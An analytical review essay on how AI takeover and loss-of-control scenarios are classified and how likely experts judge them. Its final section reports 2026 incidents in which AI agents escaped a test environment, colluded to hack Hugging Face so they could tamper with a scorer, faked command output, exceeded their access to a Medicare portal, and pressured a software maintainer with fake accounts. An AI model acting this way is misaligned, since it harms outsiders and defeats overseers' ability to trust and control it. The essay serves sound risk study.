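| A security AI locks people out of vital systems | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole United States | $13.3 trillion | Bounded |
| An AI helps terrorists release biological weapons | COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | Bounded |
| People shut down the Production Web | The Great Depression | $16.7 trillion | Bounded |
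| An AI releases a highly lethal virus | Deaths of 25–35% of humanity, at $50,000 a life | $120 trillion | Bounded |
| Humanity dies out (four scenarios) | Average of the world's wealth and an older estimate | $543.5 trillion | Strict |

The estimates are very rough. The security AI could cost anywhere from $1.3 trillion to $25.4 trillion, depending on the hurricane. The categories are so wide that most scenarios would keep theirs even if the figure were wrong by a factor of ten. The email assistant is an exception. If it raised the rate of anxiety disorders by 0.2 percentage points instead of 1, the cost would be about $1.3 billion and the scenario would become a deviation.

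Using one figure for both measures is a more serious problem, because it puts every scenario on the same diagonal line and in practice leaves the graph with one dimension. A one-day crash that cost $100 billion would get the same persistence score as a failure that cost $100 billion over twenty years. Stix and colleagues accept that the two measures can differ but think they are close enough for these 12 scenarios.

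They also conclude that bounded loss of control is the main concern of the literature, because it covers eight of the 12 scenarios. But the 12 scenarios come from only eight works, and two of those works supply five of the bounded ones. Five works contain a bounded scenario and four contain an extinction, which is close to an even split. One work is in both groups because its Production Web story has a best case, in which people manage a ruinous shutdown, and a worst case, in which they die. The two cases have the same route and the same failure, so they differ in degree only because the story ends differently.

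None of the 12 scenarios costs less than the threshold, and Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" should not cover small events such as the deleted database. That inference is weak because they looked for works about the implications of future AI progress, which would include few small events anyway. Their better argument is that the European code lists loss of control among *systemic* risks, which must have a significant effect on the European market, and one deleted database does not.

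The largest gap comes from measuring harm in money. A takeover that left everyone comfortable might have no economic cost. Stix and colleagues leave out gradual disempowerment because its outcome is too uncertain to price. They price extinction for two works about the disempowerment of humanity, which treat extinction as a likely or salient form of disempowerment. *Colossus* would fit especially badly, because a few nuclear explosions would put it in the bounded range by cost, yet nobody can take control back by the end of the film.

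### Whether people can regain control

Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (May 2026) builds on the idea of a taxonomy of loss of control but first sorts events by whether people can regain control. If they can't, planners can only act beforehand, by making essential systems harder for any AI to seize, so that an event that would have been impossible to reverse becomes "extremely costly" to reverse. The irreversible category includes both extinction and futures in which people survive but have no say, so *Colossus* fits there.

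For events that people can reverse only with great difficulty, the second question is whether the event is accidental or adversarial. An event is adversarial if an AI intentionally undermines human control, and accidental if people lose control for other reasons, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for anyone to supervise.

The response depends on whether the event is an accident or the work of an adversary. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic interruptions that people set up in advance and can quickly reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices plunge. Against an adversary, officials should take increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because an adversary could wait for a quick reset. Three severity classes then indicate whether the event calls for little restriction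 of critical infrastructure, substantial restriction, or a widespread emergency shutdown.

The blackout scenario shows what a planner could decide with each scheme. In it, AIs balance the power grid by cutting off customers, and some eventually block human intervention. A government could use the scenario's $2.3 trillion cost to compare the blackouts with pandemics and hurricanes and decide how much to spend on preparing for them. It could not use that figure to decide how to respond once the blackouts began. Stix and colleagues advise limiting where companies deploy AI, what resources it can use and what it has permission to do, but these are precautions, and they apply to both bounded and strict cases.

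The second scheme would let the government choose between an automatic interruption and a deliberate escalation, if it knew which kind of event it faced. The blackouts look adversarial because the AIs resist people, but also accidental because they act only to balance supply and demand. Gruetzemacher recognises that complex systems can behave like an adversary without a strategy, but the framework does not cover detection or verification. Officials would therefore need another way to identify the event, possibly within minutes.

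The classes are also partly circular. An event belongs in the middle severity class if it warrants substantial restrictions on infrastructure, so officials have to decide what response it warrants before they can classify it. Gruetzemacher reduces this problem by adding separate measures: an adversary's capability, the speed of an accident, and, in both cases, how deeply the AI is embedded in essential systems.

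Gradual disempowerment, which is not among the 12 priced scenarios, counts here as an accident. The recommended response, a circuit breaker, suits it badly. Circuit breakers react to sudden changes, so a loss of influence over twenty years might never trip one. If it did, the breaker would cut off systems that people could no longer live without.

### Chains of reasoning from a podcast

Sorting whole scenarios hides the reasoning that leads people to believe or reject them. In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025 and later extended, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to recover that reasoning from the Lex Fridman podcast's long interviews, many of them with scientists and technology executives. They analyzed almost all of the first 493 episodes, which ran from April 2018 to March 2026, and found 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI.

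For each conclusion, the researchers identified the chain of premises behind it and labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. Yampolskiy, for example, argued on the podcast that guaranteeing safety forever would mean writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. He reasoned that an existential mistake allows no second try, and concluded that permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. His argument also needs the unstated premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. About three-quarters of the conclusions rest on at least one unstated premise.

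Two language models separately extracted chains from a summary of each guest's views, and a third compared the results and produced the final version. Two doctoral students then checked 200 chains against model-written summaries rather than the recordings, and accepted 196 without reservation. They had already reviewed an earlier version of the output on the same 30 summaries, with weaker results, so a fresh set would have been a stricter test.

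On existential risk, 106 conclusions were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues then had the models group chains that relied on the same mechanism. These were the most frequent:

| Mechanism | Side | Chains |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that leave no place for people | Pessimistic | 14 |
| Technology, including AI, outgrows people's ability to manage it | Pessimistic | 11 |
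| A self-improving AI escapes human control | Pessimistic | 10 |
| Nobody has a credible near-term path to superintelligence | Optimistic | 10 |
| AI advances faster than safety work | Pessimistic | 9 |
| AI is a tool, so the danger is human misuse | Optimistic | 8 |

Only four chains describe a hostile uprising like Skynet's, which supports the view that people who worry about AI seldom expect it to hate them. Another seven describe a few organisations or states using AI to control everyone else. These resemble the Omega Team's plot and would not count as AI takeovers if the AI stayed obedient.

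The exact ranking is less reliable. A guest who expects a self-improving AI to escape and then pursue its own goals could fit the first row or the third, and the second row includes biotechnology and nanotechnology. The counts also depend on whom Fridman invites. They don't show which mechanism is most likely, since 14 people can make the same mistake.

The chains preserve the order of events but contain little information about the route to power. In the most frequent chain, the AI acquires the wrong goals, seeks resources, and then "competes against, overrides, or displaces humanity". The chain omits how the AI does this, whether by force, persuasion or a handover.

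The study is more informative about why people disagree. Koçak and colleagues compared 7,526 pairs of conflicting conclusions about existential risk and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the two speakers settled everything else. On average, 40 per cent of these were about causes, 26 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about facts and 11 per cent about values. For instance, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun agrees with Yampolskiy that extinction would be unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks a world with many good AIs could recover from a bad one. Evidence could in principle narrow both differences. Guests may not mention their values, but values played a small part even though the models tried to fill in unstated ones.

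### The charge that scenarios are speculation

The steps guests leave out of their chains may matter more than the points they dispute. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for similar omissions in academic papers about AI and existential risk. They searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science and found 233 records. They removed 45 duplicates, kept 110 articles after reading the abstracts, and dropped another 29 on closer reading. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the remaining 81 papers.

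Almost none of those papers described the material, economic or institutional conditions behind the future it predicted. Most treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing, although AI depends on chips, electricity, data centres, investors and governments that allow it to operate. Bareis and colleagues point out that the papers' starting conditions did not include trade conflicts over chips, financial bubbles or the concentration of data centres in a few hands.

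This is a serious objection to classifications as well as to single stories. If an author doesn't explain who owns an AI's computers, who supplies their electricity and who has the authority to switch them off, readers can't judge whether the AI could take power by the route described. An author who ignores such constraints can reach almost any ending. Readers would learn nothing about the world from even a careful sorting of a hundred such stories into exclusive and exhaustive categories.

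Bareis and colleagues also object to the way many of the papers use numbers. One puts the chance of human-level AI within a few years at 5 per cent, and another argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Such figures seem precise, make the people who give them look like experts, and make action seem necessary. Politicians and journalists have limited attention, so focusing on extinction leaves them less for the market power of technology companies or the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. The reviewers conclude that most of these futures are "wishful worries" rather than plausible ones that policymakers should prioritise.

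*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) makes a broader version of the charge, tracing speculation about AI to science fiction, quasi-religious hopes and the interests of the technology industry. Grba's best point is that Bostrom describes how a superintelligence might take over the world but takes for granted that one could exist. Grba also sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. This is close to Pinker's objection and has the same answer.

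### Replies to the charge

The 81 papers are a poor sample of the scenarios that people now argue about. Bareis and colleagues ran their search on 27 September 2024, before *AI 2027* and *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. They chose the two databases because they expected the journals there to hold arguments to a high standard, but researchers have published much of the work on takeover scenarios as reports and forum posts. Several of those works, including *AI 2027*, Critch's Production Web story and *Gradual Disempowerment*, give institutions a central role. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases don't cover every view, but the missing authors they mention are critics of the existential-risk literature.

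This criticism is weaker when the search is wider, but it still applies. Stix and colleagues included think-tank reports and online scenarios, such as *AI 2027*, and still found that 28 of 40 scenarios were too vague for them to estimate the economic cost. Leaving the ending vague is a different fault from leaving out an institution, but both give readers too little to check.

Some of the neglected constraints have also been less restrictive than critics expected. The philosopher David Thorstad, in one of the few papers that Bareis and colleagues single out for approval, argued that slower hardware growth and falling research productivity make runaway growth in machine intelligence implausible. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is evidence against this, though physical limits could still slow AI later.

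Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the premises of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and found little support for its causal claims. Critics say that talk of existential risk drives hype and investment, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the worry and the rise in generative AI funding, which grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Technology executives signed the best-known statement on extinction risk, but so did academics, politicians and campaigners who don't share their financial interests. More investment in AI could also pay for work on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues also examine two other objections common in the press, one about human frailty and one about the checkpoints at which people could intervene.

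One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI training. Bareis and colleagues advise readers to look for such interests, though an interest doesn't make an argument wrong. A more important limit is that the reply concerns the effects of talking about extinction. A danger can deserve public attention even if most published stories about it leave out crucial steps.

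Bareis and colleagues accept speculation, which they think can free people from old habits of thought, but they ask authors to start from strong premises and real constraints. Anyone coding scenarios could apply this standard by recording whether each one explains who owns the AI's computers, who supplies them and who could shut them down. The race ending of *AI 2027* would do well because it specifies the company, its access to computing power and the committee that votes. All three entries would be blank for Bostrom's scenario of an AI that turns the solar system into a computer. A blank would not prove a scenario impossible, but it would show its author and critics which assumption to debate.

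## Estimates of how likely each route is

Counting published arguments shows which dangers people write about, but not which they consider most likely. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked researchers that question in August 2020 (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). They wrote to 135 people, most of them at organisations that work on AI safety and governance, and 75 (56 per cent) replied.

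Respondents had to suppose that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe, and then estimate the probability that each of these scenarios was the one that happened:

- **Superintelligence:** a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- **Influence-seeking:** several AIs that have accidentally learned to seek influence fail catastrophically (Christiano's "bang").
- **Easy-to-measure goals:** AIs pursue poor stand-ins for what people want, and people permanently lose some influence (his "whimper"). This option excluded cases that also fit either of the two above.
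- **War:** people fight a catastrophic war that would not have happened without developments in AI.
- **Misuse:** someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war.
- **Other.**

The average answer was between 15 and 18 per cent for each of the five named scenarios and 25 per cent for "other". The medians were lower, at 10 to 12.5 per cent for the named scenarios and 20 per cent for "other", because a few respondents gave very high figures. Every scenario had at least one respondent who put it at 70 per cent or more.

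Nearly two-thirds of respondents gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10 per cent or less, but they picked different ones, so the averages make the group look more undecided between the scenarios than its members were. Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (a random answer) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

A reader of the survey calculated from its results that work on cooperation was about half as important as work on alignment. Clarke replied that the scenarios overlap and don't correspond to separate fields of work. Better cooperation between countries, for example, would probably make both war and misaligned AI less likely.

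The 2020 survey is dated, since it was conducted two years before ChatGPT's release and before *AI 2027* was published. Newer estimates by route are scarce because most surveys cover only the overall risk. AI Impacts found that the median machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction from human-level AI at 5 to 10 per cent, but did not divide that figure by route. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes the same limit in two surveys from the 2010s, and adds that people who think the question is silly may not respond. That bias could be stronger in the 2020 survey, since nearly everyone invited to take it had chosen to work on the subject.

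### What "other" contained

"Other" had the highest average of the six options, so the scenarios that researchers discussed most in 2020 left out about a quarter of the risk they saw. "Other" combines many possibilities, so its high average doesn't mean that a single missing scenario was more likely than any of the named ones. Most of the missing scenarios that respondents described had no public write-up.

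Part of the quarter assigned to "Other" may come from how the survey defined a catastrophe. According to comments under the LessWrong copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the definition covered any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. That includes a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential, which may fit none of the five named scenarios. One reader pointed out that it also includes a nuclear war that an aligned AI would have prevented had it been built in time. The survey's authors had intended to include such cases, but agreed that they should have told respondents so. "Other" may therefore include catastrophes that happen because an AI wasn't built, as well as those that AI causes.

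Martin, who had access to everything that respondents wrote under "other", reports in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* that they described failures in automated infrastructure, breakdowns between AI systems, and a gradual erosion of values, institutions and human abilities. The last of these resembles the argument made more than four years later in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which adds that economies, states and cultures have served people because they needed people to take part, and that cheaper or better machines would remove that need.

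Martin used these answers to redraw the categories for catastrophes that don't involve a takeover by misaligned AI:

| Category | What happens | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | AI causes or worsens a catastrophic war | Moderate | High |
| Totalitarianism | AI helps one ideology gain permanent control | Low | Moderate to high |
| Decay | AI makes civilisation more fragile | High | Moderate to low |
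| Non-anthropocentric disaster | The future seems acceptable but loses something of great value, for instance because conscious AIs suffer | Unclear | Unclear |

The ratings are Martin's own first impressions. The new categories are more informative than "other", but some stories are still hard to classify. In one of Martin's stories, a dominant AI company manipulates public opinion and politics to make its monopoly impossible to challenge. Martin classifies it as decay, but a second coder might reasonably choose totalitarianism.

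### Takeover by a small group of people

Martin's totalitarianism category is mostly about people who use AI to take power, like the Omega Team in *Life 3.0*. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) identify three things that would make such a coup easier: AI workers that are loyal only to the head of an institution, AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access to AI that is good at the tasks a coup requires.

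A post that introduces their study, also titled *AI-enabled coups* (2025), compares this route with AI takeover step by step. Both begin when people develop superhuman AI. In an AI takeover, the AI is misaligned and seizes power for itself, while in a coup it seizes power for a small group that controls it. The two could look almost identical from outside until someone found out whose orders the AI was following. The study is mainly about control of one country, but Davidson thinks a group seeking world domination might well start with a coup in whichever country leads in AI.

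*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published under a pseudonym in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. This estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend.

More than half of the 23 per cent involves a head of government. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that depend on the head of an AI company alone total only about 8 per cent, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which could see the threat and has the means to stop it. nonplus gives wide ranges around these figures, which combine intuition with a simple model whose inputs are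 also intuitions.

This 23 per cent cannot meaningfully be added to the survey's figures, because the two are shares of different things. The survey's figures are shares of worlds in which AI has already led to an existential catastrophe, while the 23 per cent is a share of worlds in which superintelligence exists and alignment has worked. The latter excludes most of what the survey's three misalignment scenarios describe.

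An invented example shows how much the conditions matter. Suppose superintelligence has an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century, and alignment then has a 50 per cent chance of working. Small-group control in such worlds has an overall probability of:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23 ≈ 0.09

Now suppose that AI has a 20 per cent chance of leading to an existential catastrophe, and that misuse accounts for 16 per cent of those cases. The overall chance of a misuse catastrophe is:

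0.2 × 0.16 ≈ 0.03

These two results, 9 and 3 per cent, are at least on the same scale, but adding them would be wrong. Some seizures of power by a small group are also misuse catastrophes, so the sum would count them twice. Others may not be existential catastrophes, if the group rules well or later gives up power.

### Why splitting a category raises the total

Both sets of estimates also depend on how their authors divided up the possibilities. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed *support theory*, which holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description brings some amount of evidence to mind, which they called its support, *s*. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

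P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A broad description usually brings less to mind than a list of its parts, so if A consists of A₁ and A₂:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

In one experiment, Stanford students estimated the probability of various causes for a randomly chosen American death. On average they gave "natural causes" 58 per cent, but their figures for heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" added up to 73 per cent, although these three cover the same deaths. The average estimate for unnatural causes also rose, from 32 per cent as a single category to 53 per cent when split into accidents, homicides and others.

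Suppose that someone assigns a support of 2 to "AI takes power by force" and a support of 8 to "it does not". The judged probability is 2/10, or 20 per cent. A questionnaire then replaces the first phrase with "AI takes power by commanding weapons or by disabling infrastructure". If each part has a support of 1.5, the total is 3 and the judged probability rises to 3/11, or 27 per cent, even though the person has learned nothing new about AI.

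The 2020 survey offered six options, including three for misaligned AI but only one for war. The median respondent put 50 per cent on the three misalignment scenarios together, the same as if the probability were divided equally among the six options. This could be a coincidence, and most respondents clearly did not divide it equally. But if the survey had listed "misaligned AI" once and split war into three kinds, misalignment would probably have received a smaller share. Likewise, nonplus might have reached a lower total than 23 per cent by estimating small-group control in one step, although thinking about the obstacles to each route may instead have reduced the total.

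The larger figure is sometimes more accurate, because a list can remind people of real possibilities they had forgotten. More than 90 per cent of American deaths had natural causes, so splitting that category brought the students' estimates closer to the truth, while splitting unnatural causes made them less accurate.

People can underestimate a category like "other" because they forget what belongs in it. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with a fault tree of reasons why a car won't start. People who saw the full tree put about 8 per cent of failures under "all other problems". The researchers removed several major branches for another group, which should have put about 47 per cent in that category to account for the missing causes but put only 14 per cent there. The quarter that AI researchers gave to "other" may also have been too low, because they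 could not easily imagine what the list left out.

### Why detail makes a story more convincing

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more likely, because whenever the detailed version happens, the simple version happens too. People who judge the detailed version more likely commit the *conjunction fallacy*. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1983 with a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Asked which was more probable, 85 per cent of 142 students chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller".

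Professional forecasters made a similar mistake about world events. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group for the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. The typical estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the suspension with an invasion. The invasion provided a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

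The race ending of *AI 2027* contains a comparable step. Suppose a reader sees a 6 per cent chance that a major government will put AI in charge of its forces and be unable to take back control. The reader then hears a version in which AI advisers in two rival countries first persuade each government that the other is building terrifying weapons. If a third of all such handovers would happen that way, the detailed story has a probability of:

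0.06 × 1/3 = 0.02

The reader might nevertheless say 8 per cent, because the story explains why a government would do something so reckless. But the handover in the story can't be more likely than handovers in general, which the reader put at 6 per cent. If the story has revealed a real route that the reader had overlooked, the reader should raise the general estimate to at least 8 per cent. If the story is merely vivid, the reader should lower the estimate for it to 6 per cent or less.

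Different wording can reduce the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about heart attacks in a health survey, 65 per cent of respondents committed the fallacy when the question used percentages, but only 25 per cent did when it asked how many people out of a hundred fitted each description. Someone estimating a takeover could imagine a hundred possible futures and count those with any handover, then those with this particular one. This makes inconsistent answers less likely, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence about how often governments would hand over control.

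### What experts say now

Christiano, who wrote the whimper and bang scenarios, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026 and gave several new estimates that November. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he puts the chance of an AI takeover within three years at nearly 50 per cent if AI companies fail to take proactive steps. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's estimate for the next year alone as about 10 per cent.

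He also put the chance that AI will be *able* to overthrow the government within a year at one in three if nobody slows down, according to the podcast host Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. The two one-year figures are compatible, since an AI that is able to take over might not do so, either because its goals are acceptable or because people stop it. If both figures assumed the same conditions, they would imply that such an AI takes over about 30 per cent of the time.

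Other estimates are lower or concern different events. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AIs better than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50 per cent. Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, puts it at about 20 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton's own figures vary. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as giving a 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within twenty years, and elsewhere as putting the "existential threat" above 50 per cent.

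| Source of the estimate | Event | Period or condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | Within one year | About 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Within three years, if companies take no proactive steps | Nearly 50% |
| Christiano | AI is able to overthrow the government | Within one year, without a slowdown | 1 in 3 |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion produces AIs better than any human expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
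| Erdil | The same | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Hinton | Human extinction | Within twenty years | 10% |
| Machine learning researchers | Human extinction | From human-level AI | 5–10% |
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control the future | Superintelligence this century, with alignment solved | About 23% |

Only Kokotajlo and Erdil estimated the same event over the same period, and they disagree mainly about timing. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. They also disagree about how future AIs would treat people, and whether the mostly pleasant behaviour of current AIs is good evidence about that. This second disagreement is about the mode of failure, since it concerns the goals AIs will end up with. Bensinger and colleagues are pessimistic about those goals, and set out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view that human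 extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods.

Of the sources in the table, only nonplus divides a probability among routes, so two experts who both say 10 per cent may expect quite different routes to power. The scenarios they describe give some indication of which routes they expect. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a scenario that Christiano described in November 2026. A swarm of AI agents inside a company takes control of it and escapes, billions of copies take over internet-dependent infrastructure, and the AIs then overthrow the American government. Christiano thinks this could plausibly happen within six to twelve months. In 2019 he had argued that failure would probably *not* resemble a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, and he described a long period in which people came to depend on many AI systems.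 His most prominent scenario has become faster and more violent, a change that an overall percentage would not show.

Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, makes a more basic objection to all such numbers. Unlike a lottery, an AI takeover has no known odds, because there are no past cases from which to calculate them. A figure such as 10 per cent can therefore reflect only how confident someone feels, and it looks more precise than it is. Gunitsky doesn't conclude that the danger is unreal or that people should refuse to give numbers. The objection is stronger for separate routes, because dividing an uncertain total into six parts requires further judgements with even less evidence. An overall estimate of 10 per cent may be a useful sign of how worried an expert is, but the difference between 16 per cent for one route and 18 per cent for another is far too small to guide decisions.

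## What recorded incidents show about the routes

There are no past takeovers from which to calculate odds, but in 2026 AI systems took some of the smaller steps that takeover scenarios describe. They escaped a test environment, cooperated without permission, tried to fool the software that checked their work, and attacked outsiders.

### Three incidents from June and July 2026

In June, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it opened both public and non-public files. It was working on a health research task at the time, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said officials did not believe at that stage that it had reached any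 personal information (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). Three other government systems may also have been affected, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). OpenAI angered officials by taking months to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*).

The largest incident happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models were running with some of their usual restrictions removed, in an environment without direct internet access. They found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed that month. The research groups METR and Redwood Research then studied about 1,300 transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*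 (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had used a message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

According to Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach*, Hugging Face said the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but it found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. The agents also used accounts on other services.

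Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and that responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board. On-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. Later, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, at least a week passed between the first bad behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were behind the hack. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

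Also in July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, ran an exercise with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. During the exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted.

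| Incident | Who acted | What went wrong | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | One OpenAI agent | It went beyond its task, and OpenAI reported it late | Access to non-public files |
| Hugging Face | About 700 agents, mostly copies of an internal OpenAI model | They cheated on a test, containment failed, and staff let the test continue after an alert | Access to internal data, credentials and outside accounts |
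| UK test | Claude Mythos 5 | It attacked an outsider during a test | None |

None of the three incidents is known to have cost anywhere near $1.4 billion, so all of them would count as "deviation", the mildest degree of loss of control in the scheme by Stix and colleagues. The scheme measures harm done, so a single agent that read the wrong files and 700 agents that attacked a company together would get the same label.

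### Where the incidents fit badly

Even "who acted" is hard to code for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity, and an unreleased prototype for most of the rest. A coder could record the actors as two models or as 700 agents. Counting agents makes sense because each had its own task, but some cooperated, risking failure at their own tasks to gather information for the others.

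The recorded motive also changed within weeks. OpenAI first reported that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. The investigation later found that agents had worked out a general way to get the answers within four hours, but feared that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. The closest of Bostrom's categories is wireheading, but someone classifying the incident in July would probably have called it theft of the answers.

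Telling over-persistence from hostile intent is harder. An over-persistent agent pursues its assigned task past the limits that people set, while a hostile one wants to harm people or escape their control. Hugging Face logged about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, but a hostile agent could have produced much the same logs. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigators could judge this because OpenAI had given them the agents' step-by-step reasoning, which Hugging Face did not have during the attack.

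Even with that access, the distinction is unclear. In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents faked the output of a command. They were testing ways to fool the scorer, but a person reading the transcript would see the same false output. The known fakes were easy to spot, but a better fake would be less likely to be counted.

When the UK institute replayed its test scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the attacks. But the result doesn't show that the model wanted to cause harm. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026). Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often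 that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear when a model believes the situation is real.

This uncertainty matters for Gruetzemacher's framework, in which officials may have only minutes to tell an accident from an adversary. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators published their findings more than six weeks after the week they studied.

### Asking where control failed

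Safety engineers have a method that doesn't depend on motive. STAMP, a model of accidents, treats a system as a set of controllers that must keep a process within safe limits. Engineers use STPA, the analysis based on it, to look for ways control could fail even if every part works as designed. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*.

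An analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the states that could lead to them, then maps who controls what, through which actions, and with what feedback. Next, the analyst looks for four kinds of unsafe control: failing to act when necessary, acting when unnecessary, acting at the wrong time, and acting for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst asks why each could happen.

Barrett and colleagues sort the causes by part of the control loop:

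- The controller follows inadequate rules, perhaps because regulation hasn't kept up with AI.
- The controller has a false picture of the AI, for example by assuming that it shares the designer's goals.
- The process under control, which contains the AI, behaves in unsafe ways.
- Commands or feedback arrive late, arrive distorted or don't arrive at all.

The paper demonstrates the method on one example, an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats, rather than on a set of past accidents. Its list of causes therefore shows what to look for, but not which causes are common.

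The method can be used to identify several failures in the Hugging Face incident without settling what the agents wanted. Letting the evaluation continue after the June alert was a failure to act when necessary. OpenAI also had a false picture of the process, since it meant the agents to be isolated from one another and they were not. The faked outputs distorted the feedback. Each failure suggests a repair. For example, a rule that certain alerts automatically stop a test would help against both over-persistent and hostile agents.

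However, Barrett and colleagues don't analyze interactions between several AI agents, which were central to this incident. They also leave open whether the method could work for a superintelligence. They suggest that if no effective controls are possible, the analysis could at least show designers that they shouldn't build the system.

### Which steps have appeared

The incidents contain versions of several steps from the public scenarios, usually on a small scale and for a different purpose.

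| Step | Scenario that includes it | In the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Getting out of the developer's environment | Sable | Yes, in pursuit of test scores |
| Cooperating against the developer's rules | *AI 2027* | Yes, among about 1,200 agents |
| Hiding misbehaviour from overseers | *AI 2027* | Partly, since the agents mainly wanted to fool a scorer |
| Manipulating people | Sable and *AI 2027* | Attempted against one maintainer |
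| Giving a successor hidden loyalties | *AI 2027* | Not found |
| Gaining control of armed forces | *Colossus* and *AI 2027* | Not found |

The recorded incidents do not include the steps that would give an AI lasting power. This is good evidence that no AI has taken control of armed forces, because a government would probably notice losing control of its army. It is weaker evidence against hidden loyalties, because an AI that hid them well would keep them out of the record. The METR and Redwood investigation looked almost entirely at the week of 7–13 July, but agents had used unsanctioned message boards since May, and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after that week.

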